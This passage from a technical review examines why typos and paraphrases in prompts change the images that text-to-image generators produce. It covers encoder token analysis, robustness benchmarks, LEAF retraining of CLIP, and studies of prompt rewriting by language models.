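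In SDXL Turbo, which uses CLIP, 55% of items had no token that could produce them, compared with 11% in Flux.1 schnell. When a CLIP token did carry the meaning, it was usually the item's last token, since each vector in CLIP depends only on earlier tokens. The end token alone gave a matching image for 62% of prompts, compared with 73% for the full prompt. Patching a single word also replaces the end token, so the method may underestimate what CLIP's word vectors contribute.

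### Words that go missing

If no token carries an item's meaning, the image often omits the item. In Flux.1 schnell, 11% of items had no such token, and images generated from the complete prompt omitted roughly two thirds of those (7% of all items).

The encoder wasn't always at fault. Kaplan and colleagues used a tool called Patchscopes, which inserts a vector into a new prompt and has the language model describe it. The description was coherent in about 67% of the omissions. For "tuba", the language model described a musical instrument played by blowing into a mouthpiece, but the image network drew a lamp from the same vector. The image network had probably seen too few tubas in training.

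This explanation doesn't fit a typo in a common word. If a generator draws a bicycle for "bicycle" but not for "bicylce", its image network can draw bicycles, so the problem must start with the text encoder's vectors.

### A pool by a table

Changing one word can also affect how the encoder represents another. In the prompt "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" produces a pool table, although the writer probably meant a swimming pool. To find such cases, Kaplan and colleagues encoded each item both within the whole prompt and alone, then generated images from the item's vectors in each case. If a table appears only when "pool" is encoded within the whole prompt, the encoder must have added the table to the vector for "pool".

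In 89% of cases, items did not affect each other in this way. In the conference version, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2026) give the example of "a green dog", in which the vector for "dog" contains no visual information about green. The image network itself has to combine the colour and the animal. In the other 11%, one item changed another, and 31% of those changes joined things that the prompt keeps separate, as with the pool and the table.

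The fix is to encode "pool" alone and put the resulting vector into the encoded prompt. Kaplan and colleagues tried this on 104 prompts with such errors, including one about a bat flying over a baseball stadium, and reported an 85% improvement.

These results suggest that even a good synonym can change more of the image than the object it names. For instance, replacing "table" with "desk" might turn the pool table back into a swimming pool. However, Kaplan and colleagues did not test rewordings.

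### What this suggests about misspelled words

Their results also suggest what may happen when a typo splits a word into pieces, but this is an inference, because they left out the misspelled prompts in DrawBench, a set of 200 difficult prompts from the developers of Imagen. For a correctly spelled word like "pelican", the encoder has learned to gather the meaning of several pieces in one of them. A typo produces unfamiliar pieces, but the image should be fine if the encoder still gathers the right meaning in one of them. Otherwise, the object may disappear, or a piece with its own meaning may add something else to the image.

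The closest direct evidence comes from language models. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan and colleagues traced how Llama2-7B reassembles a word that has been split into pieces. In the first two layers, the last piece draws heavily on the pieces before it. Later layers then add a vector for the whole word, stored in the model's weights. For 93% of correctly spelled words that the researchers had split artificially, the original word was the closest match to the last piece's vector in at least one layer. For misspelled words, the figure was 66%, so the model never recovered the word by this measure in about a third of cases. T5 may do better or worse. When it computes the vectors for a misspelled word, it can also use the words after the typo, which Llama2-7B and CLIP can't do.

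Patching could test the inference in an image generator. Researchers would generate images from each fragment of a misspelled word and compare them with images from a correctly spelled word split into the same number of pieces. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* used this kind of control for language models, comparing "you" + "neg" with "y" + "oung". If "y" + "oung" produces a young swan and "you" + "neg" doesn't, the wrong letters caused the failure rather than the splitting.

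### How much a paraphrase moves CLIP's vectors

Rewordings without typos also change the vectors. Two benchmarks measure the effect in CLIP by comparing texts with existing images, without generating any.

Lee (2025), who is not the Lee behind HEIM, held the image constant in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*. The test uses 40,000 MS-COCO images with five captions each. For each caption, a program writes up to six paraphrases and up to six versions with a different object, colour or number. Most of the paraphrases only add a phrase such as "a photo of", but some use synonyms or the passive voice. If $s(I,c)$ is the cosine similarity between image $I$ and caption $c$, the invariance error is the average change caused by a paraphrase $c'$:

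$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{inv}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,s(I,c) - s(I,c')\,\big|.$$

The table gives results for five of the nine models.

| Model | Average change with a paraphrase | Average drop with a changed meaning | True caption scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.009 | 0.027 | 87% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 91% |
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 90% |
| SigLIP base (384 pixels) | 0.058 | −0.021 | 46% |
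| SigLIP2 base | 0.041 | 0.008 | 65% |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes its text encoder from CLIP ViT-L/14, which seems fairly stable on average, since a paraphrase changes its score a third as much as a wrong detail lowers it. The effect of a wrong detail depends heavily on the kind of detail, however. In the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16, a wrong object lowered the score by 0.037, but a wrong number lowered it by only 0.004, half as much as paraphrases moved it up or down (0.008).

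The SigLIP results are suspicious because SigLIP classifies photographs well, which it could hardly do if it couldn't tell a caption about a dog from one about a cat. Lee attributes the results to SigLIP's training method, but an error in preparing the text for the model would also explain them.

Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues (2025) reached a less reassuring conclusion about CLIP in *PRSM*. They used captions such as "A photo of a young female academic" as search queries and checked whether paraphrases retrieved the same images. For queries $q_i$ and $q_j$, with $R_k(q)$ as the top $k$ results, the overlap is

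$$\frac{|R_k(q_i) \cap R_k(q_j)|}{k}.$$

| Change to the query | Shared images in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| "an image of" becomes "a picture of" | 89% |
| "an image of" removed | 79% |
| Synonym for one attribute, such as "young" | 70–74% |
| Synonyms for both attributes | 63% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 64% |

PRSM also compares the full rankings and reports a correlation below 0.04 for every kind of change. This is hard to reconcile with the table, because if replacing "image" with "picture" leaves 89% of the top 100 in place, it is unlikely to scramble the rest of the list almost completely. The correlations may contain a calculation error, so the overlaps are better evidence.

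The overlaps are compatible with Lee's small changes in similarity. When many images have almost the same score, a change of 0.009 can move dozens of them in or out of the top 100. The new results may fit the query just as well as the old ones, and some results should differ because few synonyms mean exactly the same thing.

*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (Tran and Rossetto, 2025) included typos in a similar search test, with 190 queries and about a million video frames. Typos and other character changes changed the search results less than synonyms and paraphrases did. Qiu and colleagues had found the opposite when matching captions with photographs, where typos did far more damage than a more formal style. The findings may differ because Tran and Rossetto counted any change in the results, while Qiu and colleagues counted only failures to find the right match.

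### Why a shifted vector can leave the picture unchanged

Tran and Rossetto found that queries whose vectors moved further generally had larger changes in their search results, but the relationship varied between models. In an image generator, it can be looser still, because the image network doesn't use every part of a vector equally. Cross-attention multiplies each token's vector $e$ by two learned matrices to get its key and value. If a typo changes $e$ by $\delta$, the new key and value are

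$$W_K(e+\delta) = W_K e + W_K\delta, \qquad W_V(e+\delta) = W_V e + W_V\delta.$$

A change $\delta$ of any size has no effect on the image if $W_K\delta$ and $W_V\delta$ are both zero.

Suppose each vector has two numbers and the image network uses only the first. Changing (3, 1) to (3, 9) lowers the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors to 0.60 but doesn't change the image. Changing (3, 1) to (2, 1) lowers the similarity only to 0.99 but can change the image. This is one reason to expect the weak relationship that Gao and colleagues found between changes in the encoder's output and changes in the images.

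Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed how much of the vectors some image networks can do without in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*. For each token in a prompt, they encoded unrelated sentences containing the same token and averaged its vectors. The average keeps the token's general meaning but loses its connection with the rest of the prompt. They made three versions:

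- one with an average for each separate token
- one that averages only over sentences where the pieces form the same word, which distinguishes "housework" from "workhouse"
- one that also requires the word to be in the same position in the sentence.

The table shows scores out of 100 on GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about objects, numbers, colours and positions. The last column uses the averages for words in the same position.

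| Generator | Normal vectors | Averaged vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 66.0 | 63.9 |
| Flux.1 schnell | 70.4 | 70.7 |
| Flux.2 Klein | 82.3 | 71.3 |

For the first two generators, replacing every vector in the prompt barely changed the GenEval score. The images may still have changed, because GenEval checks only whether they match the prompt.

The separate-token version is the most relevant to typos. A vision-language model compared GenEval images made with this version to those made with the normal vectors. For Stable Diffusion 3, it rated 44% of them at least as good. The figure rose to 69% when the averages kept the pieces of each word together. It also rose for Flux.1 schnell (from 53% to 59%) and Flux.2 Klein (from 33% to 44%). These image networks therefore benefit when the encoder joins the pieces of a word, and a typo is likely to disrupt that step.

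### From CLIP to T5 to large language models

Developers have moved to larger encoders over time:

| Generator | Year | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | CLIP |
| Imagen | 2022 | T5-XXL |
| SDXL | 2023 | Two CLIP encoders |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2024 | T5-XXL and two CLIP encoders |
| Flux.1 | 2024 | T5-XXL, plus a summary vector from CLIP |
| Flux.2 Klein | 2026 | Qwen3, a large language model |

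According to *GRAN-TED* (2025), image generators have recently adopted language models as text encoders because these models are better at interpreting instructions and how the parts of a description fit together. Some recent generators use language models that also accept images.

The case for larger encoders goes back to Imagen. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, found that enlarging the text encoder improved images more than enlarging the image network did. They also trained two image networks of the same size, one with T5-XXL and one with CLIP. Their automatic scores on MS-COCO captions were similar, but human raters preferred the T5 version for how well its images matched the prompt in all 11 DrawBench categories.

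A larger language model doesn't necessarily make images match their prompts better. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) compared CLIP and T5-XXL with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, all larger than T5-XXL's encoder. When the image network received only the vectors from the language model's last layer, the match was worse than with T5. According to *GRAN-TED*, recent work gets better results by averaging the vectors from all layers.

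### Do image networks use what richer encoders provide?

Spingarn and colleagues conclude that image networks often need only the meaning and order of the words, and they question the push for larger encoders. Their results support this for short prompts in Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux.1 schnell. The evidence is weaker for Flux.2 Klein, the newest of the three and the only one that uses a large language model as its encoder. Using averaged vectors lowered its score on prompts that name two objects from 92.7 to 58.9. Its higher normal score may depend partly on the context that averaging removes.

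Averaged vectors also did worse on harder prompts. On DrawBench, the vision-language model selected images from the normal vectors in 37% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the generator, and images from the averaged ones in 15% to 28%. On a benchmark of long, detailed prompts, the averaged vectors matched or beat the normal ones in only 42% to 57% of comparisons.

The averages still come from the large encoders, so the experiment doesn't show that a small encoder would do as well. A large encoder may represent individual words better, especially rare ones, even if the image network doesn't use much of the context. Testing this would require training the same image network with large and small encoders, as Saharia and colleagues did.

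Averaged vectors did at least as well as the normal ones in only 4% of comparisons for SDXL and 0.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two older generators. Both use a U-Net, an older type of image network, while the three newer generators use transformers. To isolate the effect of network type, Spingarn and colleagues trained a small network of each type on pictures of coloured shapes, with the same T5 encoder. The averaged vectors did at least as well in 68% of comparisons for the transformer and 26% for the U-Net. Findings about how vectors affect images in Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL may therefore not apply to newer generators, even when the encoder is the same.

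### Comparing encoders on typos

Researchers can't simply connect T5 to an image network trained with CLIP, because the network has learned to use only CLIP's vectors. They can replace an encoder with a retrained version that gives similar vectors. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did this in SDXL, where they tested typos found by search on the original and retrained CLIP encoders. To compare different kinds of encoder, researchers have to train a new image network of the same design for each one.

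The experiment by Saharia and colleagues comes closest to such a comparison for typos. Raters preferred T5 to CLIP in the DrawBench category of misspelled prompts, such as "Tcennis rpacket". But T5 won every other category too, so its advantage may have nothing to do with spelling. The raters also didn't compare images from the misspelled prompts with images from correctly spelled versions, so the experiment can't show which encoder loses less from a typo. T5-XXL's encoder is also far larger than CLIP's and was trained on different text.

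No published experiment appears to compare how much typos affect CLIP, T5 and a large language model when each is paired with the same image network design. In Tran and Rossetto's search test, a CLIP model with Llama 3 as its text encoder was among the most stable under typos, but so was an ordinary CLIP encoder retrained on character changes. A larger encoder may help, but it isn't the only way to reduce the effect of typos. It also doesn't solve the problem. Spingarn and colleagues left DrawBench's misspellings and rare words out of their tests because the generators, including Flux.2 Klein, often failed on them even with normal vectors.

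## Two repairs: retraining the encoder and rewriting the prompt

A typo in a common word can spoil an image because it changes the vectors that the text encoder produces. Developers can retrain the encoder to produce better vectors for misspelled prompts, or change the prompt before it reaches the encoder. LEAF, a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, retrains CLIP's text encoder. Many commercial image generators instead use a language model to rewrite the prompt, mainly to add detail rather than fix spelling.

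### How LEAF retrains the encoder

LEAF trains the encoder to give a misspelled caption the vector that the original encoder gives the correct one. If $f_0$ is a frozen copy of the original encoder and $f$ is the new one, training looks for

$$\min_{f}\; \sum_i \;\max_{c_i'\,:\; d(c_i,\,c_i')\,\le\, k} \lVert f_0(c_i) - f(c_i') \rVert^2,$$

where $c_i$ is a caption, $c_i'$ a misspelled version, $d$ the edit distance and $k$ the number of edits allowed. The maximum selects the typo that moves the vector furthest from the original, and training then reduces that distance. DialectGen's repair for dialect words also uses a frozen copy of the encoder as the target.

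Because the target vectors come from the original encoder, the new encoder can replace it in Stable Diffusion without retraining the image network, which has already learned to use such vectors. However, the match is incomplete because the loss compares only one vector for the whole caption. Stable Diffusion's image network receives 77 token vectors, and the loss does not directly constrain the others.

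Finding the worst typo for every caption would make training very slow. Two versions of an existing search took 15 and 118 seconds for a batch of 128 captions. LEAF instead tries a space at 50 random positions in the caption, keeps the position that moves the vector furthest, and then tries 50 random characters there. This took about three seconds per batch and gave almost the same robustness. The full training went through 80,000 captions 30 times on a single graphics card.

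### One character and no new words

LEAF changes only one character per caption ($k = 1$), and the change must not create a new English word. "Bear" can become "bezr" but not "beer". Without this rule, the encoder would learn to give "beer" the vector for "bear", which would make it worse at representing beer.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured the effect of the rule with two classification tests. In one, CLIP assigns photographs to ImageNet categories by comparing them with the category names. In the other, it sorts news items into four topics by comparing each text with one picture per topic. The last column gives the accuracy on news items after a search changes one character in each item to try to make CLIP misclassify it. All figures are percentages.

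| Typos used in training | Photographs | News items | News items with a searched typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 78.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, no new words | 74.7 | 78.2 | 54.4 |
| Searched, no new words | 72.6 | 78.0 | 63.2 |
| Searched, new words allowed | 65.5 | 78.2 | 66.3 |

On typos found by search, training on random typos gained 9.9 points and training on searched typos gained 18.7. Random typos therefore provided about half the benefit, without a search or any loss of accuracy on photographs.

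Allowing typos to form new words during training lowered accuracy on photographs by another seven points, from 72.6% to 65.5%. The vectors for different category names had moved closer together, which made the categories harder to tell apart. Training with new words also gave the highest score in the last column, but the search in that test could create new words, so its typos resembled those in training.

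Limiting changes to one character per caption worked better than allowing two. With the rule in place, a second edit raised the last score only from 63.2% to 63.5% and lowered accuracy on photographs from 72.6% to 70.5%. The rule depends on a dictionary that lacks some words. For example, it lets "grass" become "grads" because the dictionary doesn't contain "grads".

### Results in image search

In another test, CLIP searched MS-COCO for the photograph that matches each caption. The measure was recall@1, the percentage of captions for which the right photograph ranked first. The typos were chosen to move each caption's vector towards that of an unrelated text.

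With CLIP ViT-L/14, which supplies Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder, one changed character cut recall@1 by 11.8 points, from 49.11 to 37.31. After retraining, the same change cut it by only 3.7 points, from 48.71 to 45.06. With two changed characters, the original model scored 30.66 and the retrained one 40.22.

The retrained models in this test also had a retrained image encoder, so the improvement may not come entirely from the text encoder. On correct captions, retraining lowered the scores of larger models more. OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 fell from 60.64 to 55.98, but the retrained version still beat the original when captions contained a typo (52.30 against 47.93).

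### Results in generated images

For image generation, Abad Rocamora and colleagues replaced the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and both text encoders in SDXL. They searched for the most damaging typos separately for each version. The table gives average CLIPScores, multiplied by 100, for images generated from MS-COCO captions.

| Characters changed | Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | Stable Diffusion 1.5, retrained | SDXL, original | SDXL, retrained |
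|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | 31.90 | 31.80 |
| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 28.33 | 29.37 |
| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 24.65 | 27.14 |
| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 19.07 | 22.45 |

Retraining the encoder helped, but most of the loss remained. One changed character lowered the original Stable Diffusion 1.5's score by about four points, and retraining recovered only 0.43 points, or 11% of the loss. In SDXL, it recovered 29%. With two changed characters, retraining recovered 27% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 34% in SDXL.

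The vectors improved much more than the images did. In Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder, the similarity between the vectors for correct captions and the same captions with one changed character rose from 0.56 to 0.87. The images may have improved less because LEAF doesn't directly train the vectors for individual tokens. A loss that included those vectors might repair more of the images, but typos can change the number of tokens, so it would need a way to match tokens between the two captions.

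On Flickr30k captions, the retrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored slightly lower than the original with one changed character (30.37 against 30.72) but higher with two (28.43 against 27.71). Retraining improved SDXL in both cases.

Typos also made Stable Diffusion 1.5's images more likely to set off its filter for sexual content, and retraining the encoder reduced this effect. Changing two characters raised the share of flagged images from 0.64% to 2.16%. With the retrained encoder, the share was 0.62%.

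### Would it help with ordinary typos?

All these tests used searched typos, many of them unlike anything a person would type, such as "gr#izzly" and "8hree". Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained one version on random typos but tested it on searched ones. No published test appears to measure how much LEAF improves images from prompts with random typos. The closest evidence is Tran and Rossetto's search test, which generated no images. In that test, a CLIP encoder retrained on character changes was among the most stable under typos.

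The cost on correct prompts matters because most prompts contain no damaging typo. On MS-COCO captions, the retrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 gained 0.43 points when a caption contained a searched one-character typo and lost 0.50 when it was correct. If a share $q$ of prompts contains such a typo, the average improves only when

$$0.43\,q > 0.50\,(1-q),$$

which requires $q$ to be above 54%. For SDXL, the gain was 1.04 and the loss 0.10, so 9% is enough. Ordinary typos do less damage, which leaves less to repair, so the true thresholds may be higher. On this evidence, LEAF is a reasonable choice for SDXL if typos are common or someone may be searching for harmful ones, but a poor choice for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in everyday use.

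LEAF's published encoders are all versions of CLIP. A developer could apply the same loss to T5 or a large language model, but would have to test whether the image network still works with the retrained encoder.

### Rewriting before generation

Correcting the prompt doesn't change the encoder. Autocorrect ranked first among three simple correctors in ProTIP's comparison, but such programs mostly look at one word at a time. A language model can use the rest of the sentence to correct a word, and it can also expand a short prompt into a long description.

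DALL-E 3 made prompt rewriting a standard part of image generation. According to Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, DALL-E 3's API sends the user's prompt to GPT-4 by default, which adds detail or restructures the text. The image model receives the new version, and the user isn't told. Lin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *PE-OPSD*, write that many industrial systems now include such a rewriter, and cite the technical reports of HunyuanImage 3.0 and Qwen-Image-2.0.

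Generators benefit from rewriting because their training captions are often long and detailed, while users write short prompts. Lin and colleagues compared three rewriters with the same generator, Z-Image-Turbo, on the GenEval benchmark:

| Rewriter | Average prompt length (tokens) | GenEval score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 73.7 |
| PromptEnhancer-7B | 198 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 153 | 85.0 |
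| PromptEnhancer-32B | 156 | 85.9 |

The smallest rewriter produced the longest prompts but almost no improvement, so length alone doesn't explain the gains. Rewriting also slows generation. Z-Image, a related generator, took 9.7 seconds per image without a rewriter, 19 with PromptEnhancer-7B and 44 with PromptEnhancer-32B.

A rewriter that works well with one generator may not help another. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark of especially difficult prompts, tested two of the same rewriters with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the strict score from 14.9 to 33.0, but PromptEnhancer-32B gave almost no overall improvement. The benchmark includes prompts that require calculation or knowledge of physics, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.6 Sol working out what the picture should show.

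These scores measure how much rewriting helps in general, not whether it repairs typos. Testing that would require giving the rewriter correct and misspelled versions of the same prompts. A language model can probably correct "bicylce" easily, but it may also change an unfamiliar word that isn't a typo, as when one changed "matha" to "math" in DialectGen.

### When rewriting makes the image worse

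Jahani and colleagues found that rewriting prompts can hinder users who know exactly what they want. In December 2023, they asked people to reproduce a given picture with an image generator in at least ten attempts. The analysis covers 1,893 participants, each randomly assigned to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 with its usual rewriting, or DALL-E 3 with an instruction to leave the prompt unchanged. They scored each prompt by the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the target and the generated image, averaged over ten images.

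DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2, but having GPT-4 rewrite the prompts erased 58% of the improvement. The full effect may be larger, because the instruction not to rewrite prompts didn't prevent all rewriting. About half of DALL-E 3's advantage without rewriting came from people adapting their prompts to the better model. Hidden rewriting can interfere with this adaptation, since a user who changes one word can't tell whether a new image reflects that word or something GPT-4 added.

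The task is a hard test of rewriting because any added detail that isn't in the target lowers the score. The result therefore doesn't contradict the gains on GenEval, where the images only have to contain what the prompt mentions. Someone who asks for "a cat on a sofa" with no particular picture in mind may welcome the added detail.

Some rewriters lose even content that the prompt mentions. In *VisualPrompter*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested three existing language models trained to write prompts for attractive images. A vision-language model answered questions about whether the requested content appeared in the images. For Flux.1 dev on one benchmark, the share of "yes" answers was 79.1% without rewriting, 76.9% with Promptist, 75.5% with NeuroPrompts and 51.5% with BeautifulPrompt.

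Wu and colleagues' own method raised it to 84.3%. The method generates an image from the user's prompt, checks which requested things are missing, and adds detail to the prompt, mainly about those things. The comparison somewhat favours this method because Qwen2-VL models find the missing things and also grade the final images.

### How often a rewrite changes the meaning

Kim, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards*, checked the rewritten text directly by asking a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whether each rewrite contradicted the original prompt in any of five respects. The table gives the percentage of rewrites with each kind of contradiction for 64 difficult prompts.

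| Rewriter | Style | Objects | Attributes | Numbers | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAG | 15.6 | 37.5 | 35.9 | 10.9 | 31.3 |
| Promptist | 7.8 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| EvoPrompt-DE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Plain paraphrasing | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RATTPO (Kim and colleagues' method) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

PAG and Promptist are language models trained to write prompts that score well on fixed measures of image quality. The other three methods instruct a general language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to rewrite the prompt. On 64 easier prompts of about five words, PAG changed at most 6.3% of the prompts in any respect and Promptist at most 4.7%, so the trained rewriters had the most trouble with the difficult prompts.

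Finding no changes in 64 prompts is still consistent with a true rate as high as 4.6% at 95% confidence. More importantly, the judge had instructions to ignore additions that are compatible with the original prompt. RATTPO turned a prompt about a car on a road into one about a cream-colored classic car in the Mediterranean countryside, with olive trees and lavender fields. These additions don't contradict the original, but a user who pictured a city street would get the wrong image.

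Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, counted such additions. They used a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, to revise prompts whose images had failed in some way. It expanded prompts of typically 10 words to between 22 and 25. In 59% to 74% of the revisions, it added a setting or lighting that nobody had requested. For example, when a generator drew three monkeys instead of four, the revised prompt repeated the number four but also put the monkeys on a mossy log at sunset.

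Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeing is Believing* that rewriters guess too much about missing details because they usually work from text alone. Their method first generates an image from the original prompt and shows it to the rewriter. This gives the rewriter some visual guidance, but the image already contains the generator's guesses about whatever the prompt leaves open.

### Training the generator on rewritten prompts

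A developer can also use rewriting only during training, which avoids the delay for each image. In Lin and colleagues' method, a student network receives the short prompt $c$ and a teacher copy receives the expanded version $c^+$. The student learns to make the same prediction as the teacher by minimising

$$\lVert v_{\text{student}}(x_t, t, c) - v_{\text{teacher}}(x_t, t, c^+) \rVert^2,$$

where $x_t$ is a noisy image at step $t$ and $v$ is the predicted direction in which to change it. This resembles LEAF, except that it changes the image network's response to a prompt instead of the text encoder's vectors. Z-Image-Turbo's GenEval score rose to 86.3, slightly above the 85.0 it reached with GPT-5.6 Sol rewriting every prompt.

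The generator may also learn unwanted habits from the rewriter. Li and colleagues demonstrated this by telling their rewriter to put warm sunset light in every scene. After five rounds of training on its revisions, more than 80% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium showed a sunset, up from 2.2% before training. Lin and colleagues' measures of alignment and visual appeal might not detect such a habit, because a sunset rarely conflicts with a prompt and people may like it.

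Li and colleagues' solution uses two versions of each revision that differ only in the detail that went wrong. For the monkeys, $r$ describes four of them on a mossy log at sunset, and $\tilde r$ describes three of them in the same scene. The training target is

$$v(c) + \lambda\, w\, \big[v(r) - v(\tilde r)\big],$$

where $\lambda$ and $w$ set the strength of the correction. The log and the sunset appear in both revisions, so their effects largely cancel, and the difference mainly reflects the number of monkeys. With this target, sunsets stayed below 4%, and the main alignment score rose by about 11 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Qwen-Image-2512 but only about 2 for Flux.2 Klein.

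### Different rewrites of equivalent prompts

Rewriting could make an image generator less sensitive to small changes in wording, or more. Let $C'$ be the user's wording, $R$ the rewritten prompt and $X$ the image. The image depends on the user's wording only through the rewritten prompt, so

$$I(X; C') \le I(R; C').$$

The image can't contain more information about the original wording than the rewritten prompt does. If the rewriter produces the same rewrites with the same probabilities for "bicycle" and "bicylce", the rewritten prompt contains no information about which spelling was used, so the typo can't affect the image.

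But a rewriter may respond to differences that the image model would have ignored. It might expand "a grey house" into a house on a London street and "a gray house" into one in an American suburb. Language models are sensitive to spelling, as *TokSuite*'s results show. They also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different rewrites and produce different images even when the image model's seed is fixed.

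None of the rewriting studies described here tested whether equivalent prompts get equivalent rewrites. Researchers could test this by collecting many rewrites of each wording, generating one image from each rewrite, and comparing how much the images differ within each wording and between wordings.

The wording of a prompt still affects the images. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna write 160 paraphrases of each difficult prompt and kept the one whose SDXL-Turbo images contained the most requested content. On new seeds, the average score rose from 0.475 to 0.617 out of 1. This method reverses the search for damaging typos by looking for the best wording instead of the worst. Some paraphrases may have added helpful detail, so the gain may not come purely from equivalent wordings.

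### Evidence on image models from 2026

No published test appears to measure how typos or paraphrases affect prompt alignment in GPT-Image-2.5, FLUX 3, Nano Banana 2.1 or Qwen Image 3.0. *APE* (2026) still describes prompt sensitivity as a problem for current image systems.

The closest is a benchmark by Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque (2026), which tests six image models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash. *Imag-Eval* includes a second version of some prompts, with typos and synonyms, but reports the effect only on writing inside the picture, such as the words on a sign. This writing departed further from the requested text when the prompts contained typos, and in 30% of the failures the models made different spelling mistakes from the ones in the prompt.

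That result is weak evidence about whether a misspelled "bicycle" still produces a bicycle. If a sign is supposed to contain a typo, a model that corrects the spelling loses points, but the same correction would help it draw an object whose name is misspelled. Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque also used a single seed for all images, and their comparison doesn't separate the effect of typos from that of synonyms.

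*Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) compared 18 models on Chinese and English prompts, and some models ranked differently in the two languages. In one category, for example, GPT Image 1.5 overtook Nano Banana 2.0 for second place when the prompts were in English. But translation changes a prompt much more than a typo does, and a change in ranking doesn't show how much any one model's images got worse.

Spingarn and colleagues observed that Flux.2 Klein, released in 2026, often failed on DrawBench's misspelled prompts and rare words. This is still the most direct sign that models released that year continue to have trouble with misspellings. They didn't compare those prompts with correctly spelled versions, so we can't tell from their results how much of the failure the spelling caused.
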